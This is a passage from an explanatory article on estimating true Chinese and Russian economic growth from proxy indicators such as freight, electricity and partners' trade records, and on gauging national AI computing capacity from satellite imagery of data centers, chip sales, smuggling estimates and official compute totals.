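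An index might combine electricity, freight and retail sales, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. Because the correlations are equal, the three indicators get equal weights, and the index captures (1 + 2 × 0.6)/3, or 73 percent, of their combined variation. If electricity is one standard deviation below its trend in some quarter, freight is two below and retail sales are on trend, the deviations sum to −3. The standard deviation of such sums is √(3 + 6 × 0.6), or 2.57, so the index is −3/2.57, or −1.17.

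To express this in GDP growth, an observer needs two more numbers:

estimated growth = trend GDP growth + index × standard deviation of GDP growth around its trend

With a trend of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the estimate is 3.6 percent. China CAT is published in standard deviations, without this conversion. Its reading for the fourth quarter of 2025, published in June 2026, is −0.486. That means growth was about half a point below trend if the standard deviation of Chinese growth is one point, and about a full point below if it is two. Official GDP can't be used to find the right standard deviation, because a government that smooths its reported growth rate also makes the standard deviation smaller.

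Economists at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington do make the conversion. Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *What Happens in China Does Not Stay in China*, use a larger set of series, including property data, car sales, other countries' exports to China, night-time lights and pollution. They extract the common movement with a dynamic factor model, which in its basic form consists of two equations:

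indicator(i,t) = λ(i) × f(t) + noise(i,t)

f(t) = φ × f(t−1) + shock(t)

Here f is the unobserved state of the economy, λ measures how strongly each indicator responds to it, and φ measures how much of last period's state carries over. The second equation lets the model keep estimating f when a series arrives late or a government stops publishing it, so the model is more useful than principal components for a country that withholds data.

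One result suggests that the factor tracks real activity. Barcelona and colleagues find that when China's authorities expand credit, an increase in new lending of 1 percent of GDP raises output by 1.2 percent as measured by their own index. They find no significant effect on official GDP, though it is hard to believe that so much lending did nothing. The test slightly favours the index, because people buy flats and cars on credit and the index includes both.

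### What trading partners record

An index built from Chinese series still depends on Chinese statisticians. *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019) therefore chooses among candidate indexes by comparing them with China's imports as reported by its trading partners. When a German firm ships a machine to Shanghai, German customs records the sale, and Beijing has no influence over German customs. The San Francisco Fed adds up partners' exports to China and Hong Kong, leaves out trade between the two, and adjusts the total for inflation. An index that rises and falls with these imports probably tracks real activity.

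Partner-country trade data can also cast doubt on GDP figures directly. According to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026), these data suggest that China overstated growth in the first quarter of 2025, and China CAT suggests the same for 2022.

The San Francisco Fed warns that trading partners' data are probably more informative about the years before roughly 2018, because trade disputes may have disrupted the signal since then. Tariffs and export controls lead traders to send goods through third countries, and BOFIT (2026) notes such rerouting in trade between the United States and China. Suppose partners sold China goods worth 100 last year and 104 this year, but 5 of this year's goods went through a country that the exporter recorded as the final destination. Recorded exports to China would be 99, so a 4 percent rise would appear as a 1 percent fall. Firms also rush to import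 before a tariff takes effect and then buy little for months, so the data reflect the timing of tariffs more than demand.

Chinese policy makes imports an even weaker signal of growth. Beijing wants domestic firms to replace foreign suppliers, and when they succeed, output grows without a matching rise in imports. An observer who trusts the import benchmark would mistake this for weak growth.

Price changes can also make import values misleading. BOFIT reports that the value of China's imports in June 2026 was 36 percent higher than a year earlier. Copper ore and concentrate imports rose 34 percent in value, while their volume fell slightly. The volume of crude oil imports fell 41 percent after the closing of the Strait of Hormuz raised prices, but China had large stocks to draw on, so the decline was not a sign of a slump. Imports of data processing equipment rose 160 percent in value. That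 might reflect AI investment, but imported equipment adds nothing to GDP until someone puts it to use, because the accounts subtract imports from spending.

### Rival estimates of Chinese growth

Several groups have used these methods, or variations on them, to estimate China's growth rate. Their estimates for the same years differ by more than two percentage points.

*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a Fed Board note from June 2025, gives the assessment most favorable to Beijing. It updates an earlier index to the end of 2024 and concludes that official figures had not recently overstated growth. BOFIT's *In China, official 2025 GDP figure aligns with target* (2026) puts growth in 2025 about one percentage point below the official 5.0 percent, and Rhodium Group puts it at roughly half the official rate. *Gauging the Strength of China's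 Economy in Uncertain Times* (2025), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, falls between the extremes. It finds growth since 2021 moderately slower than reported but "not nearly as weak" as pessimists believe.

| Estimate of growth, percent | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 (January to September) |
| Barcelona and colleagues | About 5 in recent quarters | None | None |
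| BOFIT | Below 4 in the second and third quarters | About 4 | 3.2, 3.1 and under 3.5 in the first three quarters |
| Rhodium Group | 2.4 to 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.0 | 1.0 to 2.5 (forecast from December 2025) |

The 2026 figures have not narrowed the disagreement. BOFIT's own calculations of second-quarter growth ranged from 1.2 to 4.7 percent, which includes the official 4.3 percent. For the third quarter, BOFIT's *Slight rise in China’s official 3Q growth figure* (2026) puts growth more than one percentage point below the official rate, with the range still wide. BOFIT's forecasters evidently don't fully trust their own indicator and give the official figures some weight too. Their November forecast is for growth of around 4 percent in 2026. The indicator averaged a little over 3 percent in the first three quarters, so fourth-quarter growth would have to exceed 6 percent to reach that.

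### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap between Rhodium's estimate and the official figures is in investment. The comparison below breaks growth down by type of spending, using the middle of Rhodium's range for 2025 and the official figures for the first three quarters.

| Contribution to 2025 growth, percentage points | Official | Rhodium Group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
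| Investment | 0.9 | −0.95 | 1.85 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Total | 5.2 | 2.75 | 2.45 |

Investment accounts for three quarters of the gap, and Rhodium is slightly more generous than Beijing about exports.

How far real investment fell depends on how fast building and machinery prices fell. Yicai Global's *Is the Chinese Economy Running Out of Gas?* (2025) estimates that real fixed investment grew by 1.8 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, although nominal spending shrank slightly. In December, BOFIT's *China's economic growth slowed as the year progressed* (2025) still suggested that real growth for the whole year might be positive, with investment prices down by 2 to 3 percent in June. But nominal spending then fell by about 15 percent in the fourth quarter and finished the year down 3.8 percent. If prices fell by 2 to 3 percent over the year, real investment shrank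 by roughly 1 to 2 percent. Since investment is 40 percent of GDP, that would take 0.3 to 0.7 points off growth, less than Rhodium subtracts but still far from the official figures, in which investment adds to growth. Inventories would close some of the remaining gap.

BOFIT accepts China's nominal GDP and public price indexes and tests only whether the official deflator is right. It builds seven alternative deflators, some by using official price indexes to convert each sector's value added into real terms and others by reducing a large set of price indexes to a few principal components. In the third quarter of 2025, when nominal growth was 3.7 percent, the sector method gave average real growth of 3.5 percent and the principal components gave 5.7. The first result implies that prices barely changed, and the second that they fell by almost 2 percent. The overall average was a tenth of a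 point below official growth, but this agreement means little because the two methods' results lie on opposite sides of the official rate. If local officials invent sales, nominal GDP itself is too high and no deflator will reveal it. Rhodium doesn't accept the nominal figures, which is one reason its estimate is lower.

The Fed Board's index uses a different set of series, which favors production. Chinese industrial output has, if anything, exceeded its pre-pandemic trend, while retail sales have fallen well below theirs. Barcelona and colleagues attribute this gap to strong foreign demand, since net exports contributed more to growth in 2020 to 2024 than in any five-year period since the financial crisis. They also argue that official growth is no longer suspiciously smooth. However, they measure smoothness over rolling five-year windows, and a window ending in late 2024 still includes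 the lockdown of early 2020, when an enormous swing in growth could explain much of the change. Their data also end before the investment slump of late 2025.

No new industry has replaced property, which also supports Rhodium's low estimates. Tian, Wright and Feng (2026), in *China’s “New” Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, estimate that property, traditional infrastructure and petrol cars shrank from about 23 to 17 percent of GDP between 2023 and 2025, while electric vehicles, batteries, solar, power construction, AI and robotics together grew from 5.5 to 6.3 percent. AI alone grew from 790 billion to 1,264 billion yuan, or 0.6 to 0.9 percent of GDP. Even if this entire amount were value added, the AI sector would have directly contributed only about 0.2 percentage points a year to nominal growth.

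These shares are in current prices, though, so they understate the new industries' real output. The value of battery output rose by 25 percent in those two years, but its volume more than doubled. Solar output fell by 38 percent in value but rose in volume. Real GDP measures volumes, so the new industries may have offset more of the property slump than Tian and colleagues allow. The same problem will arise with AI services, whose prices fall even faster.

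On balance, official growth in 2025 was probably too high, and an overstatement of about one point fits the evidence better than one of two and a half. Rhodium's investment estimate is at the low end of the range consistent with falling prices, and indexes that rely mainly on production data put growth well above 2.5 percent. The 2026 data have moved toward Rhodium's view in one respect, as fixed-asset investment fell 7.2 percent from January to September (Li 2026, *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year*). But Rhodium had called exports the most important variable for the year, and in June their value was 27 percent higher than a year earlier, lifted by demand from the AI boom.

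### How a lasting acceleration disappears

These disputes are all about whether growth is lower than reported, but for detecting AI-driven growth, the more serious problem is how the two Fed indexes handle the trend. China CAT subtracts it. The Fed Board's index adds back a trend, but takes it from official GDP. Barcelona and colleagues explicitly assume that official GDP is informative about long-run growth and that the other indicators are more accurate only about the cycle around it. *ChinaNow*, the quarterly version of their index, is also meant to capture the business cycle. A lasting AI-driven rise in growth would be a change in the trend, so these indexes would remove it.

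Suppose a country has grown by 4 percent a year for a long time. AI raises its growth to 5, then 6, then 7 percent, where it stays, but the statistical office keeps reporting 4. Every indicator grows exactly in line with true output, though real indicators track it much less closely. An observer estimates the trend as the average of the latest ten years. This method is simpler than the one the Fed economists use but has the same effect.

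| Year | True growth | Estimated trend | Deviation from trend | Official trend plus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The fourth column is what an index like China CAT would show, and the last is roughly what the Fed Board's approach would give. Both show a boom that peaks in year 3 and then fades, which most economists would take for an ordinary business cycle. By year 12 both have returned to normal, but the economy is 37 percent larger than the official accounts show.

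Revisions make the problem worse because analysts often estimate a past trend from the years on both sides of a date. Once year 8 is over, an eleven-year average centered on year 3 is 5.9 percent, so the deviation for year 3 shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.1. Gradual change, which most economists expect, is even harder to detect. If AI raises the growth rate by another 0.3 points each year for a decade or more, the centered average rises just as fast, and the deviation is zero throughout the middle of the period.

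In this example, the moderate rise from 4 to 5 percent would cause a deviation of at most 0.8 points, no larger than a normal fluctuation. Only explosive growth would stand out. A jump from 4 to 20 percent over three years would cause a deviation of almost 13 points, but people would notice growth that fast without an index.

The same limitation applies to falsification. Like the index that Clark and colleagues fitted to official GDP, the Fed Board's index inherits any overstatement already in the official trend. Its finding that China did not overstate growth in 2024 is therefore evidence against a recent, sudden exaggeration, but provides little evidence about a permanent one. Beijing had a motive to manage the trend itself. BOFIT's *Alternative measures point to lower Chinese GDP growth than official figures suggest* (2019) notes that the 2019 growth target served President Xi Jinping's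 goal of doubling real GDP between 2010 and 2020. That goal required average growth of 7.2 percent a year, so smoothing growth from year to year would not be enough to meet it if the ten-year total fell short.

BOFIT's method does not remove trends, so it could in principle register a lasting acceleration. But Kerola (2018), whose *In search of fluctuations* laid the groundwork for the method, set out to recover missing fluctuations while "taking no stand on the level of the growth rate". The method would also detect AI-driven growth only through nominal GDP. If AI doubled the quantity of some service and halved its price, nominal GDP would not change, and an outdated price index would miss the gain completely.

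### Repairing the index

The easiest fix is to estimate the trend only once, from the years before AI mattered, say up to 2022, and extend it unchanged. In the example above, the deviation then rises to 3 points and stays there. Where growth was already slowing, as in China, the extended trend should keep slowing, and the estimated deviation will depend on how quickly it slows.

A frozen trend shows that growth has changed, but not what the growth rate is. For that, the observer has to leave the trends in the data and translate them into GDP without using the suspect country's own GDP. One way is to estimate, from countries with reliable statistics, how fast each indicator usually grows at a given rate of GDP growth:

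average indicator growth = a + b × average GDP growth + error

Each indicator's growth, averaged over about five years to even out the business cycle, implies a GDP growth rate of (indicator growth − a)/b. The best combination weights each of these estimates by b²/s², where s is the typical size of the error. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

| Indicator | a | b | s | Five-year average growth | Implied GDP growth | Weight |
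|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports, from partners' records | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 8% | 6.0% | 0.25 |
| Electricity, without data centers | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6% | 6.5% | 0.44 |
| Rail freight | −2 | 1 | 2 | 4% | 6.0% | 0.25 |

The weighted average is 6.2 percent. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights, or about one percentage point, if the three errors are unrelated. If official growth is 4 percent, the gap is a little over two standard errors, which is reason for suspicion but not proof. A moderate rise would not be detectable with this calculation.

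Trading partners' records are the most valuable anchor because the suspect government doesn't produce them, but trade policy can shift their a. If domestic firms replace foreign suppliers fast enough to cut import growth by three points a year, the import line of the table falls from 6 percent to 4. The observer should therefore compare countries under similar tariffs, add the exports of countries through which goods are rerouted, and check whether the estimate holds without the import line. Night-time lights can serve as a fourth anchor.

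Repairs of this kind will not reveal growth in services that leave no physical trace. Most of the eight series in China CAT cover goods, buildings and power. Yicai's proxy for Chinese GDP at least includes a private survey of service firms, alongside trade records from China's trading partners. But such surveys mostly record how many firms report improvement, so a firm growing by 7 percent and one growing by 30 percent may give the same answer. Yicai also fits its proxy to official GDP, so the proxy's average depends on the official trend.

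### Russia

Russia is a harder case than China because the government stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022 and the war has changed what the economy produces. An index for Russia would have to use the remaining data, mainly rail freight, electricity, night-time lights and trading partners' records.

Russian Railways carried about 4 percent less freight in 2024 than the year before, while official GDP grew by more than 4 percent. Under the invented freight line in the table, which was meant for five-year averages, a 4 percent fall in freight implies that GDP shrank by 2 percent. Freight alone can't support that conclusion. Sanctions pushed coal and other exports from western routes onto crowded eastern lines, military trains compete for the same track, and an arms factory can add a lot of value per ton of freight. The fall is consistent with the independent inflation estimates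 that imply Russian output was below its 2021 level, though those are very uncertain too.

Trading partners' records can mislead when goods are rerouted through other countries, and Russia is an extreme case. Between 2021 and 2023, EU exports to Russia fell by more than half, while EU exports to Kyrgyzstan, a small economy, rose roughly tenfold. Much of that increase probably went on to Russia. Counting only direct exports would therefore exaggerate the fall in Russian imports, but adding all exports to nearby countries would include goods that stayed there. A reasonable compromise is to add only the increase over each nearby country's earlier trend.

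China filled much of the gap, and its exports to Russia rose by about two thirds over the same two years. Chinese customs data are therefore now the best outside record of what Russia imports. Customs figures are among China's more credible statistics because most can be checked against its trading partners' records, but Russia publishes no detailed figures, so China's exports to Russia can't be checked in detail this way.

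## Counting AI capacity from satellites, chips and power

AI services can grow without increasing night-time light or rail freight, but the chips that run them still need buildings, electricity and cooling. Observers can estimate how much AI a country can run by finding data centers on satellite images and working out how many chips each could hold, or by counting the chips the country has made, bought or smuggled. Both estimates have large errors, but mostly from different causes, so each can be used to check the other.

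To total the capacity of different chips, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) calculations per second. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents.

### Finding the sites

Epoch AI publishes a database of AI data centers and the method behind it. Its researchers start with news stories, company announcements, building permits and social media posts, which often give only a town or county, and then search the area on satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and recognized the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one of Meta's sites in Ohio also turned up an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

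Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a factory or warehouse:

- Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment rarely fits indoors.
- Backup generators are rows of plain rectangles beside the building, without fans.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables.

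The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that a warehouse can be as large as a data center but has trucks and loading bays along its edges. It puts the resolution needed to recognize these features at 50 centimeters per pixel. Counting a data center's cooling fans takes about 30 centimeters, which requires buying commercial images. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished.

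The signs vary between countries. In China, a plain building often encloses the substation, leaving only the cables visible. Substations may also be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. American permits fill many gaps because diesel generators pollute the air and their owners must declare their number and size. Observers of more closed countries have fewer such documents. Company announcements are a poor substitute, as the Federation found inconsistencies when it compared them with images of sites in the Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee.

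### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From the type of unit, the number and size of its fans and the floor space it takes up, the model predicts how much heat it can remove. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, so cooling capacity indicates power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

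total power = IT power × peak overhead

IT power is the power the computers draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak overhead is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch sets it at 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of their cooling capacity is 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW by the industry's standard rules. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, assumed here for illustration, the building's IT power would be 191 MW.

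The next formulas go from power to chips, computing capacity and cost:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × calculations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

cost = IT power × $38 billion per gigawatt

The two overheads cover the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip and the site's other computers. Where Epoch lacks a data sheet, it uses a combined factor of 1.74. A building with 191 MW of IT power would then have room for about 110,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each and are 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or 274,000 H100-equivalents. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would have cost about $7.3 billion. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of the price per gigawatt, and land, buildings and utilities for the other $12 billion. Epoch uses the same price at every site, so its cost figures add no information to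 the power estimate.

The type of chip is the least certain part of these estimates. Epoch seldom knows which chips a site holds, so it normally assumes they are the ones the site's owner was buying one quarter earlier. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract. The Federation accepts that satellites cannot show the chips themselves but thinks images are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Evidence since then favors the Federation on power, though Heim and Pilz still have a point about chips.

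### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch's model almost exactly matched the true cooling capacity at the two sites where Epoch obtained that figure. Elsewhere, Epoch compared the model with other evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference values. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because its first errors were larger and Epoch then tuned it partly to the same reference data. Epoch more cautiously judges that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Manufacturers' specifications would allow an error of a factor of two, depending on how hard the equipment runs.

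Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Such mistakes are easy to catch when several kinds of evidence exist. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures of 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

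Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The true total could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 times what it has found. Coverage was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If a search triples its coverage in a year, the counted total triples even if nobody builds anything. To measure growth, an observer should therefore date each site by when it began operating, not by when somebody found it. Most of the sites are American. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

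### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that its four finished buildings with dense cooling could support 286 MW of IT power. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye exclude the northern zone because its buildings have few or no cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary computers.

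Finished buildings may still be empty, so the next step was to look for signs of operation. One image shows water vapor over a cooling tower. Others show colored smears around the fans, which appear because satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart and the fans turn in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates.

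| Date | Event | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 operating | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 operating | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 operating | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 operating | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 operating | 351 | 141,000 |

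The 170 MW estimate already includes a large deduction for unused server racks. About 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly in use, and Epoch assumes the same share for Huawei's buildings. If every rack were full, the three buildings would draw about 224 MW and hold 107,000 H100-equivalents. If half were empty, the figures would be 112 MW and 53,000. The images do not show how many racks are in use.

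Cottier and Bye inferred the site's chips from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened. They estimate that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B, each worth about a third. That gives 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site would then hold about 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, which is plausible for one of China's largest sites. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it cost about $6.4 billion, but that price is based largely on American hardware, and the site uses Chinese chips.

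Epoch AI also revises the estimate when nothing at the site has changed. On 6 November 2026 it lowered the estimate from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents and the projection for 2028 from 168,000 to 141,000 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*).

Two other sites give a sense of Horinger's scale. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another large campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers SpaceX's site in Memphis, the largest in the world.

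| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

Colossus 2 has less than six times Horinger's power but about 14 times its computing capacity, because Nvidia's chips do far more calculations per watt than Huawei's. Comparing only electricity use would badly understate the American lead.

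### What electricity figures can reveal

With a peak overhead of 1.4, Horinger would draw 238 MW. At full power all year, it would use about 2.1 TWh (238 MW × 8,760 hours). China used a little over 10,000 TWh in 2025, so one of the country's largest AI sites accounts for at most about 0.02 percent of its electricity. An aluminum smelter that makes 150,000 tons a year uses about as much.

All the AI chips in China together would use a larger share of the country's electricity, but still a small one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* implies that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. They would use about 46 TWh a year at Horinger's efficiency, or about 19 TWh at that of Colossus 2, which is between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of national use. Raising national use by one percent would take fifty more sites like Horinger, which together would hold more than twice China's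 estimated stock of AI chips. A hot summer or a good year for steel can also change national use by one percent.

National power figures therefore can't show whether China's AI capacity doubled last year. They are more useful in the United States, where data centers of all kinds use 4 to 5 percent of the electricity and the Electric Power Research Institute expects them to use 9 to 17 percent by 2030. Regional figures also help. In a province that uses a twentieth of China's power, Horinger would account for 0.4 percent of the province's use, and a dozen such sites would be hard to miss. But some data centers don't get all their power from the local grid. To get Colossus 2 running quickly, its owner installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

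Electricity use also grows more slowly than computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year and power 2.3-fold.

Power figures are most useful as an upper limit on how much AI hardware can be running. If a government announces a huge AI program but electricity use near its declared sites stays flat, the chips are not there or are not running.

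### Counting the chips

The other way to count AI capacity is to start from chip sales. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch estimates sales. When a company reports its revenue from AI chips, or enough to infer it, Epoch divides that revenue by an average price. AMD took in just over $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. If all of it had come from the MI300X, which sold for $10,000 to $15,000, AMD would have shipped 330,000 to 500,000 chips.

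Huawei publishes no such figures, so You and colleagues rely on outside analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 152,000 of its 910B chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each, or about 390,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 chips, or at most 150,000 H100-equivalents. You and colleagues mostly follow SemiAnalysis because its analysis is more detailed, and they suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China.

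Measuring only the output of China's own factories would miss foreign-made parts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei, which ordered them through a Chinese proxy company. These dies were equivalent to about a million H100s.

Epoch AI has also estimated Huawei's chip production from its scarcest input, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. For each source of memory, it calculates how many chips that supply could support.

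| Chip planned for 2026 | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. It is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, under 4 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in the same year.

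Customs records can show where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. By number of chips, 何 puts China's share at 18 percent, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

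Smuggled chips are missing from exporters' records, but they sometimes create a mismatch between two countries' trade statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China's figures are more revealing here, probably because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and importers have little to hide. In the largest American smuggling indictment, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents if all the servers were for AI.

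Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips have been smuggled in two ways. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and scales the result up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods should agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer. The median estimates are 530,000 for the first and 700,000 for the second, and Epoch combines them into 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

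Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch's central value of about 25 percent relies on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are loose analogies. If 130,000 of the reported chips really arrived, a detection rate of 25 percent implies 520,000 smuggled chips, but 10 percent implies 1.3 million and 80 percent only about 160,000. More recent evidence suggests a higher total. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that, according to their data, more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or perhaps a million if most of the chips are older.

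ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up all the sources of computing power available to China.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
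| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A ChinaTalk colleague separately estimated how much computing China's AI models need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million. With errors this large, the match is partly luck, and ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. News of the Supermicro smuggling case alone raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to 312,000.

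### Why the two routes should agree

Every chip that somebody makes has to be somewhere:

chips acquired = chips in known sites + chips in undiscovered sites + chips in storage, in transit or broken

It is normal for satellite images to show much less capacity than the chip count implies, because observers never find every site and some chips may not be installed yet. It would be more alarming if the sites held more chips than the country was thought able to acquire, because that would mean it had a source of chips that nobody had counted.

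Satellite evidence should be compared with sales estimates in megawatts rather than chips, because satellite-based chip counts already rely on sales estimates to identify the type of chip. At Horinger, each chip takes about 1.5 kW of IT power. At that rate, the 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that analysts believe Huawei had sold by March 2026 would need about 1.4 GW. If images showed 3 GW of busy sites running on these chips, either Huawei had sold about twice as many as analysts believe or many of the racks were empty.

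Some of the agreement between published estimates also comes from shared data. You et al. estimate Amazon's chip volumes largely from its data centers, so those volumes can't confirm the data center estimates. Epoch says it uses only the independent parts of its ownership data when it estimates what a site contains. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China is about 9 percent of the world stock, close to the 10 percent from customs data, but ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch.

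### Official totals

The Chinese government publishes national totals of computing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations per second, but the total is easy to misread without knowing the precision of the calculations. An H100 chip can do about 2,000 trillion calculations per second with 8-bit numbers, 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and 67 trillion with 32-bit numbers.

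| If 788 EFLOPS refers to | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 8-bit calculations | 400,000 |
| 16-bit calculations | 800,000 |
| 32-bit calculations | 12 million |

The official figure counts 16-bit operations, so it amounts to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, but that target counts 32-bit operations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and treating them as if they were would make it look as though China had reached more than twice its target.

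Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article links to a government speech that put capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, twice the June figure. The research firm IDC had projected only 1,037. If the speech's figure is also for 16-bit calculations, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. It would then have added 800,000 in six months, more than Huawei's estimated output for the whole year. That is possible if the total includes many smuggled chips and chips from other companies. But a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit counting would also double the number without any new chips. Until the government states its definition, the official figures are only weak evidence that capacity doubled.

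### What escapes both counts

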